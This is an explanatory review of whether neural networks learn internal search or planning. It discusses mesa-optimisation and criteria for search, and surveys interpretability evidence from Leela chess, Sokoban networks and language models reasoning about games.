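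This distinction doesn't coincide with Demski's. Natural selection tries out many options, but it does so in the territory, with real organisms. Simon's house seller also searches in the territory, since he waits for actual offers. Looking ahead in a game has to take place in a map, because the future positions don't exist yet. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since a map is also a physical thing, and one could say that the two methods differ only in where they store information. But it matters in practice, because a chess program can lose a thousand games in its map and still win the actual game.

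### Working out the choice when it is needed

Another criterion is when the computation happens. A system that searches in this sense computes an answer for each case it is given (direct optimisation), rather than applying a function it learned in training.

Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to show when this should be worthwhile. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. A network that can do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) bits of training to build. Training divides the rest among the N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation arises. Each situation therefore gets

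(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Let P be 1,000 and let each bit of run-time search take 20 bits of training, so that f(x) = 20x. With ten situations, the total is 100 − x, and the best network does no search. With 100 situations, it is 10 + 0.8x, and the best network searches as much as possible. At x = 50, where the training bits run out, each situation gets 50 bits instead of ten. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model rests on questionable simplifications, in particular that no two situations have anything in common. As chess networks show, a learned policy can do well in new positions precisely because they share a great deal with old ones.

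Planning can be defined by a system's behaviour, without identifying the computation behind it. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) doubted that a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planning program almost perfectly just because of its inner workings. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, they proposed three signs of planning: the system should generalise across a vast range of situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

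A policy that has learned the right regularities could also show the first two signs. Benefiting from extra thinking time is more specific to search, but it doesn't define it. A program that calculates a square root by repeatedly refining one estimate gets closer with every step, although it has no options to choose from. Conversely, a chess program that always looks exactly one ply ahead can't use extra time, and MuZero became slightly worse when it ran far more simulations than in training. The test would also exclude some of the imitators that Guez and colleagues wanted to allow, since a network with a fixed amount of computation per move could match a planner's choices without benefiting from extra time.

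### Following one line or comparing several

Look-ahead means using at least one future state to choose the present action, without necessarily comparing that future with another. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) distinguishes look-ahead from search when describing the limits of the work. The paper gives evidence that Leela's network represents later moves on the best line of play, but does not test whether the network compares several lines, "what one might call *search*".

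One of their puzzles shows why a single line can be enough. White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who sees this doesn't need to consider other moves, because nothing is better than checkmate. If the line only won a pawn, the player would need to know where the other moves led, or at least have a standard for what is good enough. So following one line works like satisficing, while choosing the best move generally requires comparing it with others.

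It is harder to say what a system must compare to count as searching. Every policy network scores each legal move, and the player usually takes the highest-scoring one, so in a loose sense they all compare options. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that one such network processes different candidate moves along largely parallel internal pathways. That would support a claim of search only if the pathways evaluated what each move leads to, not just how it looks in the current position.

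Improving a single plan is another in-between case. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a network for the box-pushing puzzle refines one plan over successive rounds of internal computation, and the plan drives its actions. The network meets the criteria of run-time computation and causal dependence but not comparison, because it does not generate several plans and take the one with the highest predicted value. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is a similar case because it repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters. Hubinger and colleagues count it as search, but NicholasKees and janus note that not everyone does.

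### Giving the system a new goal

NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for retargetability. In A*, the destination is an input, so a driver can enter another town and the same procedure will plan a new route. In Monte Carlo tree search, one can replace the evaluation function. But the remainder rule in the counter game has its goal built in, so a new goal requires a new formula.

They argue that any general-purpose search must work this way, because it can't have one goal built into every step. Even a system with a single overall goal might benefit, since it can split a problem into parts and run the same search on each part with a different target. Retargetability would also be useful to safety researchers, who might be able to find a network's goal and replace it if the network kept that goal separate from the search process.

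However, a new goal doesn't always require a new search. A printed table of the best routes between every pair of 100 towns has 9,900 entries, counting each direction separately, and a traveller can use it to reach any of the towns without further planning. A chess program whose only possible goal was checkmate would still be searching. NicholasKees and janus offer retargetability as a starting point rather than a complete definition. They add that nobody knows what form a goal would take inside a network that had learned to search.

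### Whether the evaluations determine the choice

The criterion of causal dependence excludes systems that evaluate their options but choose for some other reason, like a manager who collects three bids after deciding whom to hire. Suppose a program scores three moves at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and plays the first. If a researcher raises the second score to 0.8 inside the program, the program should switch to the second move. If it never switches, whatever the scores are, then the scores play no part in the choice. The change has to be large enough to give another move the highest score, so raising the third score to 0.5 shouldn't affect the decision.

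*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The paper compares this definition with older ones from classical AI, where planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and from neuroscience, where it means choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require an explicit model of the world. The paper drops that condition because a network may have learned to predict consequences without a separate part that serves as the model.

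Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give an exact version for text. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a model has to continue a rhyme after a line that ends in "grab it". It could decide on "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there, or write the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Nainani and colleagues count the first as planning and the second as improvisation. For planning, they require two things:

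1. Before writing the word, the model has an internal feature that promotes it.
2. Suppressing that feature early on changes the next token, changes at least one other token before the word, and removes the word from the text.

If the feature has an effect only immediately before the word appears, the model is improvising. Some cases remain undecided, such as when the word was already in the prompt or when suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

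This definition doesn't require a comparison, since one future word is enough. It could also miss some real plans. If the same opening words would lead equally well to "rabbit" or "habit", a model could choose "rabbit" in advance, and suppressing that word would change only the end of the line. Nainani and colleagues don't present their definitions as complete, and they list the assumptions behind them.

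Causal dependence can also be a matter of degree. Sandmann and colleagues found that in some chess puzzles, Leela's network looks ahead to the right move, but its later layers override that move. Showing that a network contains a search therefore doesn't prove that the search made the decision.

### Why tree search is too narrow a guide

Most clear examples of search are programs that list options and score them. NicholasKees and janus think these examples are a poor guide to what a network might learn, because people often search differently.

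People compress the options before searching them, as chess masters do with chunks. A concept such as a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one) applies almost anywhere on the board. Compression leaves fewer possibilities to search, and a larger share of them are good. Someone looking inside a network for complete board positions could miss a search over such concepts, especially since compressed information is harder to distinguish from noise.

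People also search over constraints instead of solutions. A plan with 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 versions. A constraint that settles five of those decisions leaves only 32,768, so the planner can rule out more than a million versions without considering any of them. In chess, a player might look for the opponent's threats, since any good plan has to deal with them. Someone planning a long trip can work out early that it will involve a flight, whatever the exact destination. Threats and requirements like these are not possible solutions, so they don't resemble the branches of a search tree.

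The transformer architecture gives further reason to expect unfamiliar forms of search. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take per output. Its layers usually don't share parameters, so a network that needed to evaluate positions at five successive stages would have to learn the evaluation five times. NicholasKees and janus expect these limits to discourage methods that list many states or repeat the same subroutine. Transformers often seem to form a candidate answer in early layers and refine it later, so a learned search might alternate between a rough solution and the constraints it violates.

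These possibilities make negative results hard to interpret. An experiment that finds no list of candidate moves may show only that the network doesn't store candidates in a format the experiment could detect.

### Search built from heuristics

NicholasKees and janus also consider the possibility that transformers use "a giant bag of heuristics" and nothing that deserves to be called search. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, defends a bag-of-heuristics view that is compatible with search. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and understandable function that a network learns from its training data. For example, a network that detects a dog's ears and snout becomes more confident that the picture shows a dog. Each layer contains many such functions, later layers use their results, and the network generalises by combining them in new ways. On this view, a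 network may well search or plan, but it uses heuristics to carry out the steps.

"Heuristic" and "search" can describe different levels of the same program, so finding one doesn't rule out the other. A conventional chess program searches, even though it consists of additions, comparisons and table lookups, none of which is a search on its own.

The two levels can be hard to separate in practice. A network that represents a later chess move might have a general method for looking ahead, or it might have learned many specific patterns, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate. Either way, information about a future move would affect the present one. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* leaves open which of these is true of Leela. A general method should work better on combinations that never occurred in training, so unfamiliar positions would be a better test than typical ones.

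According to the post itself, some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, since one can break almost any computation into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. The more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. The post's guess is that a network uses between a thousand and a million of them each time it processes an input. The evidence so far may be biased in the hypothesis's favour, because researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures.

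## Evidence of search inside neural networks and in written reasoning

Researchers look at a trained network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input, to find out whether it searches. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text is also evidence, because it may list moves and replies.

### How probing and patching work

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a chess network represents the square where a piece will land two plies after the move the network is choosing. The researcher runs the network on thousands of positions with known best play, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the square from them. A linear probe gives each square k the score w_k · h, where h is the list of activations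 and w_k is a list of weights learned in training, and picks the square with the highest score. A probe can compute part of the answer itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random parameters.

Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on the information held at a particular place inside it. The researcher runs the network on an original input and on an altered one, such as the same chess position with one pawn moved. The researcher then reruns the original input, replacing the activations at that place with those from the altered input and letting the later layers continue as usual. If the output changes a lot, it depends on something held there.

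Researchers often measure the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the best move starts with a probability of 50%, a drop of 1 in log odds lowers that probability to 27%, and a drop of 2 lowers it to 12%.

Two related methods also change the activations directly. Ablation sets some of them to zero. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to them to see whether the behaviour shifts in the expected direction.

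| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | A simple function can recover the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Patching and ablation | The output depends on what that place contains | What the information is, and whether other places hold copies |
| Steering | Pushing the activations that way changes behaviour | Whether the network normally relies on that direction |
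| Deleting written reasoning | The answer depends on the deleted text | What the model computes without writing it down |

Probing can find information in activations that patching shows the model barely uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and had them write the second. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could often predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the word "fright" did change the rhyme. These models apparently get the rhyme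 from the earlier word when they need it, and barely use the information at the line break.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess studies mostly examine the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which chooses a move in a single pass with no external search. The network is a transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch the activations for one square at a time.

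Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve them, and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. For each one, they looked for a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. Patching with these altered positions should therefore pick out whatever Leela computes that the weaker network doesn't.

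In the puzzle from the last section, a knight sacrifice lets White's rook give checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece reaches that square until the third ply. At layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the third ply ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 across all the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, averaged 0.55.

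The information then seems to travel back to the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, the weight from the third ply's destination to the first move's destination is often large. Setting this weight to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

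Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. In 29 "rook heads", most of the attention weight is between squares a rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that moves on the third ply from carrying information out of that piece's destination square. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to compute both where the piece will go and what it would do after it arrives.

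Their probe also correctly predicted the third ply's destination 92% of the time when given the destination of the first move. The same kind of probe on a network with random parameters was correct 15% of the time.

These figures describe puzzles chosen to make look-ahead likely, so they don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

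### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies. Probes were less accurate the further ahead the move was. For the seventh ply they were poor, though still better than probes on a random network.

How much a later move mattered depended on which moves went to the same square. The effect was strongest when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had identified responded to this pattern both on plies one to three and on plies three to five. This suggests a mechanism that the network can reuse at different points in a line, but it could also be a learned response to a common tactical pattern. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network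 plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

Cruz also tested whether Leela uses more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Suppose move A leads to a strong follow-up on one square and move B to a strong follow-up on another. If the network compares the two lines, damaging the information about B's follow-up should make it more likely to play A. This often happened, and damaging the information about A's follow-up often made B more likely. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one solution.

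This result comes closest to showing that a single-pass chess network compares lines of play. Information about where one line leads affects the probability of a move that starts another. But a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one move also raises the probabilities of the others. The result is therefore consistent with a network that compares two futures, but also with one that scores each move separately, based partly on where it leads, and turns the scores into probabilities at the end.

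*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives some support to separate scoring. The researchers broke a newer Leela network's computation into features, components that respond to things such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. They then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

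| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Network confident in one move | 1.63% |
| Network undecided | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7% means that the two moves share about 13 of their 100 features. The pathways also have little effect on each other. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features in its own pathway by 67.1% on average, but changed those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. The network's design encourages this separation because each move's final score is computed from just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands.

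In one case study of such a pathway, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. When the researchers copied the feature for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto h7, where it was false, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The network was therefore using correct information about whether Black could recapture.

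The researchers also found that features concerned with defending White's pieces were the likely reason the model didn't give the winning move a higher probability. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised that probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6%. An explicit one-ply search would have found the checkmate regardless of defensive considerations, since checkmate ends the game.

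### Solutions that the network finds and then overrides

Sandmann and colleagues studied many more cases in which Leela misses a win. To see which move the network ranks highest partway through, they switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the result straight to the output stage. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a complete policy after every layer.

In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The researchers had filtered these puzzles for difficulty in the same way as Jenner and colleagues, and had kept only those where Leela would find the rest of the solution if given the first move.

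The evidence is mostly against the explanation that look-ahead had failed and an earlier layer had guessed correctly. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could still read the third ply's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Among puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first, cutting the single link in the layer-12 head removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases.

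The final choices were usually safer. The solution included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues measured this preference at each layer using the formulas for king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. Late layers gave more weight to safety than middle layers.

They then steered the network at the layer just before the override, so that it put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

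Steering may do more than uncover suppressed answers, since in the general set it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. Part of the improvement probably comes from sacrificing more readily, which puzzles reward far more often than ordinary games do. The last layer also improves play overall, as the policy read from the layer before it rates 1,670 Elo, while the full network rates 2,268.

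The network also evaluates these positions better than it chooses between them. When the researchers gave it the positions after the correct move and after its own choice, its value output was higher for the correct one in 97.0% of the puzzles. Information from look-ahead reaches the output, but general preferences about good moves also influence the choice there. An ordinary search program plays the move with the best score found by its search.

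### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban gives clearer evidence about how a network builds and changes a plan. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network for this game. It runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. It learns from rewards alone, without a simulator for trying out moves.

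*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this network's success rate in the 2019 study improved by 4.7% when it received the first image of a puzzle ten times before it had to act. The paper also cites earlier findings that such a network often pauses for a few steps without being forced to, and that its plan changes faster during those pauses. A gain from extra time is only weak evidence of search on its own, as the square-root program showed.

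Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves by training probes to predict, for each square on the board, which way the next box to leave it would move, or whether no box would leave it again. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed a route that looked promising but was blocked, and a longer route then replaced it.

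When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more and more closely. Among versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes could decode more accurately also benefited more from extra computation.

To test whether the plans determine the moves, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a long route and a short one, which the network takes when left alone. They altered the activations to indicate "never" for the squares on the short route and the direction to take for the first square of the long route. Doing this at the third layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. Their examples suggest that the network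 formed a new plan for the whole route after the researchers had changed only part of it.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler form of the same plans and traced how the network's weights produce them. At each layer, the network stores 32 numbers for every square, which makes 96 in total. The researchers call each of the 96 a channel. In many channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in one particular direction. The network extends and chooses between routes as follows:

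1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets, and mark the first squares of possible routes beside them.
2. In each round, other weights copy a mark to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker weights allow a route to turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. These can spread back along a route and erase it, which lets another route take its place.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each reduces the other's values until only the stronger one remains.

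In one test puzzle, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within a few steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

They also checked that the network needs these channels. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from the previous step caused a 57.6% drop in the success rate, while doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a 10.5% drop. The number of channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 random route channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

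Reading the channels directly also exposed a weakness of probes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to force a different action by changing either the channels for the player's movement or the activations that a probe had linked to that movement. Changing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe's activations. A probe uses any activations that help it predict, including those that merely accompany the plan.

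The weights also suggest that the network learned a general method rather than memorising many routes. It trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board when the researchers made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong to keep longer routes stable.

The network can hold several partial routes at once, then keep one and discard the others. This complicates the earlier picture of a network that refines a single plan. The selection depends more on which route connects first than on a comparison of predicted scores. Routes grow a few squares per round, so a shorter route usually connects first and is kept. The values in the channels don't reflect the small penalty that the game gives for every step.

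Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless argue that the channels act as a learned value function, and that the network is a real example of the mesa-optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. There is strong evidence that the network generates, extends and prunes plans, because the researchers traced each operation to particular weights and found the main mechanisms in four more trained networks. The claim that it evaluates plans by an objective is more disputable, since much of its preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow.

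The network's design may also make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn, because its internal state has the same grid layout as the puzzle and it applies the same weights at every square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and in a recurrent network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment remains unknown.

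### Search that language models write down

A language model can write out a search tree in words, as in "if I play here, they must block there". Chen and colleagues studied such text in four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. They held a tournament among 27 models, counting different settings for reasoning effort separately. Complete reasoning was available for only 14, which yielded 9,696 texts. The 14 included versions of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, all released by the end of 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also played, but returned only summaries of their reasoning.

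Another language model converted each text into a tree of the moves it discussed. In a check on 140 texts, these trees had an average similarity of 0.956 out of 1 to trees drawn up by a person. The deepest line in a text averaged 1.78 plies across the models, and model averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Estimates for people are higher, but researchers inferred them from moves, so the two are not directly comparable.

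Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also won more with high reasoning effort than with medium effort. The benefit seemed to come from breadth, because once Chen and colleagues accounted for how many first moves a model discussed, the depth of its lines no longer helped predict its results.

They then asked whether the written lines explain the moves the models chose. Suppose a text discusses moves A and B. The position is worth 5 to the player straight after A and 3 straight after B. The text mentions a reply to A that lowers the value to −2, and a reply to B that lowers it to 2. A player using minimax chooses B, because 2 is better than −2, while a player who ignores the replies chooses A.

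Chen and colleagues fitted both rules to the moves of 13 language models, leaving out another model that had produced too few usable trees. The rule that ignores the replies predicted the moves better for all 13. On turns where only one rule predicted the chosen move, that rule was the one that ignores the replies 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. A third rule could give the deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model.

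This result depends partly on how the rules evaluate a position. With a more general evaluation, the best weight was still zero for ten models, but it ranged from 0.21 to 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B. A shallow rule can also account for some of the future indirectly. The main evaluation counts the opponent's unblocked rows of three, so it can detect that the opponent is about to win without examining the winning move.

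Chen and colleagues also edited the written reasoning of three models. They deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened text back to the model and made it choose a move almost immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't just repeat it.

| What else they deleted | Turns on which the move changed, for the three models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
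| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the most analysis | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Text about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written reasoning affects which move is chosen, since deleting the discussion of that move often changes the choice. Keeping the paragraphs about the first move removes nearly all of this effect, and also restoring the opponent's replies makes almost no further difference.

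Deeper analysis could still have influenced the models' choices in a way this experiment would miss. A model might examine several replies and then write "so this move looks strong". That sentence mentions only the first move, so it would remain after the researchers deleted the analysis behind it. The deletions therefore show that a model can recover its choice from the shallow text, but they don't rule out that the deeper lines influenced the model while it was writing. The fitted rules are some evidence against this influence, because minimax should have predicted the moves better if the conclusions followed from the replies. Both findings concern one game and models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may use their written lines differently.

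### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) examined what this training changes by training three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tic-tac-toe. They used a full minimax search to find the correct moves and rewarded the models for matching them.

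The training greatly improved their play, but their skill depended on how the board was presented. The best model chose a correct move 73% of the time when the prompt described the board in words, and 44% when it showed the board as a drawing made of text characters. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, a model gave matching moves little more than half the time. A model that searched by applying the rules of the game would not have these weaknesses once it had read the board correctly.

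Even before training, probes could identify perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less reliable at identifying strategic facts, such as whether the player must block, and training did not improve this. Training did make the stage of the game much more prominent in the activations of the middle layers, but strategic facts were still not prominent.

Nagar and Tan also took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and patched activations from one board in each pair into the other. When they patched layer 25 of 28 at the point where the model gives its answer, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The results show where the model holds its decision shortly before it answers, but not how it reached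 that decision.

Nagar and Tan didn't look for a search tree. They probed the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so their probes would miss a search that takes place while the model writes. They also limit their conclusions to small models, this training method and this game.

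## Borderline cases between heuristic and search

Leela's policy network and the Sokoban network are hard to classify in part because researchers understand only some of what happens inside them. Other procedures are hard to classify even though every step is known. The table below applies the six criteria to ten cases. "Partly" means that a case meets only part of a criterion. For example, the remainder rule computes an answer for the current pile, but more computation can't improve that answer.

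| Case | Explicit objective | Selection | Run-time computation | Comparison | New goal | Causal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter game: full tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored table, for the counter game or all of chess | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Counter game: try and test | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Counter game: remainder | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
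| Thermostat | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Chess player that scores every legal move | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Chess network that outputs move probabilities at once | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Take-the-best | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hill climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poem or proof written line by line, without alternatives | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |

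Some of these entries are debatable, and many depend on what counts as the system. The stored table fails every criterion if the system is a player reading off a move. But a player who fills in the 21 entries just before the game tries every move from every pile and labels the results, which is clearly search. The chess player that scores every legal move raises the same problem. Its network evaluates one move at a time and a short loop picks the highest score, so only the two together compare moves.

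Using a table to choose a move can also involve searching for the current position's entry. If a complete chess table listed 10^43 positions in order, a program could find the right one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 143 comparisons. These comparisons locate the position without evaluating any moves.

### Uncertainty and single steps

Hutchinson, Stephens and seven colleagues (2012), most of them behavioural biologists, tried to agree on a one-sentence definition of search and failed. Their chapter, *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, instead describes search as having a goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, changes of position that help to find it, and often a rule for stopping. "Position" can include the time of day or the focus of attention. Under this account, leafing through a book for a passage is search, but using the index is not, because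 an index, like a lookup table, exists to avoid repeated searching.

The remainder rule isn't search on this view either, since it leaves no uncertainty. A mechanical thermostat may not count as search for the same reason, although Hutchinson and colleagues thought a system that corrects itself with delays and overshoots does resemble search. They also discuss ants that walk straight home after a winding trip by keeping track of their own movements. This method looks like pure calculation but is only approximate, and the ants routinely have to look around for the nest at the end. To classify such behaviour, an observer has to know how the method works and how often it fails.

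The biologists also require several steps, with earlier findings guiding later ones, so a single choice between options doesn't count. Take-the-best meets this condition because the person looks up another cue only if the last one failed to separate the options. A chess player that scores all the legal moves and picks the best doesn't meet it. Taken strictly, the condition would even exclude plain minimax, which examines every leaf regardless of what it has already found.

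Chess programmers also tend to say that scoring every move isn't search. Ruoss and colleagues describe their transformers as using no explicit search, and Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) uses similar language for a test that evaluates the position after each legal move. This method is typically about 150 Elo points stronger than playing the policy's top move, but slower. In game theory, by contrast, *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) treats choosing the best immediate response as look-ahead search with the smallest possible tree, a root and its children. *Selection vs Control* likewise counts a filter that accepts some items and rejects others as the most basic kind of selection, limited by having only one round.

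"Without search" also means only that no search runs outside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss's network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead internally too. This is why most entries for the network that outputs probabilities are "unknown".

### Hill climbing and writing without alternatives

Hill climbing begins with one option and repeatedly moves to a better neighbour. Suppose a machine has seven settings that score 2, 5, 6, 4, 3, 8 and 9. A program starting at the second setting compares its neighbours and moves to the third, which scores 6. Both neighbours of that setting are worse, so the program stops and never finds the setting that scores 9. The program still meets all six criteria, because none of them requires a search to find the best option. *Selection vs Control* also counts this as search, on the grounds that every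 option remains available and the program limits itself to a shorter list.

Gradient ascent, a close relative of hill climbing, follows the slope without trying any neighbours. Take the curve f(x) = −(x − 3)², whose slope at x is 2(3 − x). A program that moves by half the slope goes from x to x + (3 − x) = 3, so it reaches the top in one step from anywhere. On this curve, the rule amounts to a formula. On a more complicated curve, the same rule may take thousands of steps and end on a minor peak, and many people would then call it search, even though the program still compares no alternatives.

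Writing can also produce a very specific result without any comparison. Suppose a poet writes a 14-line sonnet by keeping the first suitable line that comes to mind, when ten would have been suitable at each step. The poet ends up with one of 10^14 possible poems, about 47 bits of optimisation in the measure Hubinger and colleagues use. Narrowing down a huge space is therefore poor evidence of search. A proof in which each line follows from the last is similar, and so is Newell and Simon's equation, which they counted as search with a branching factor of one.

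If the poet silently rejects some lines, the sonnet comes from a search, though the finished poem may look the same as one written without rejecting any. A language model writing the sonnet gives a probability to every possible next token, so it raises the same questions as the chess network that outputs move probabilities.

### The gradual argument

These cases suggest that no line separates search from everything else. One argument for this starts with a program that clearly searches, such as one that compares 35 chess moves to a depth of six plies. It would still search with one move fewer or one ply less. Repeating such cuts eventually leaves a program that considers one move and doesn't look ahead, and by the same reasoning it searches too. The reverse argument starts with a bare rule, which doesn't search. Adding one option or one ply never seems to turn it into search, which would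 mean that nothing searches. Both arguments have the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

The starting point is hard to deny, so the argument depends on the claim that one small step never makes a difference. That claim holds for most steps. Going from 1,000 equally likely options to 999 reduces the information in the choice from 9.966 bits to 9.964. But going from two options to one makes a bigger difference than removing any single grain from a heap of sand, because it reduces the information from one bit to zero. A new evaluation can then no longer change the choice, so the value of computation is never above zero.

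Whether a procedure counts as search depends on how many options it could examine, even if it examines only one. Simon's house seller may accept the first offer, but would have waited for another if that offer had been too low.

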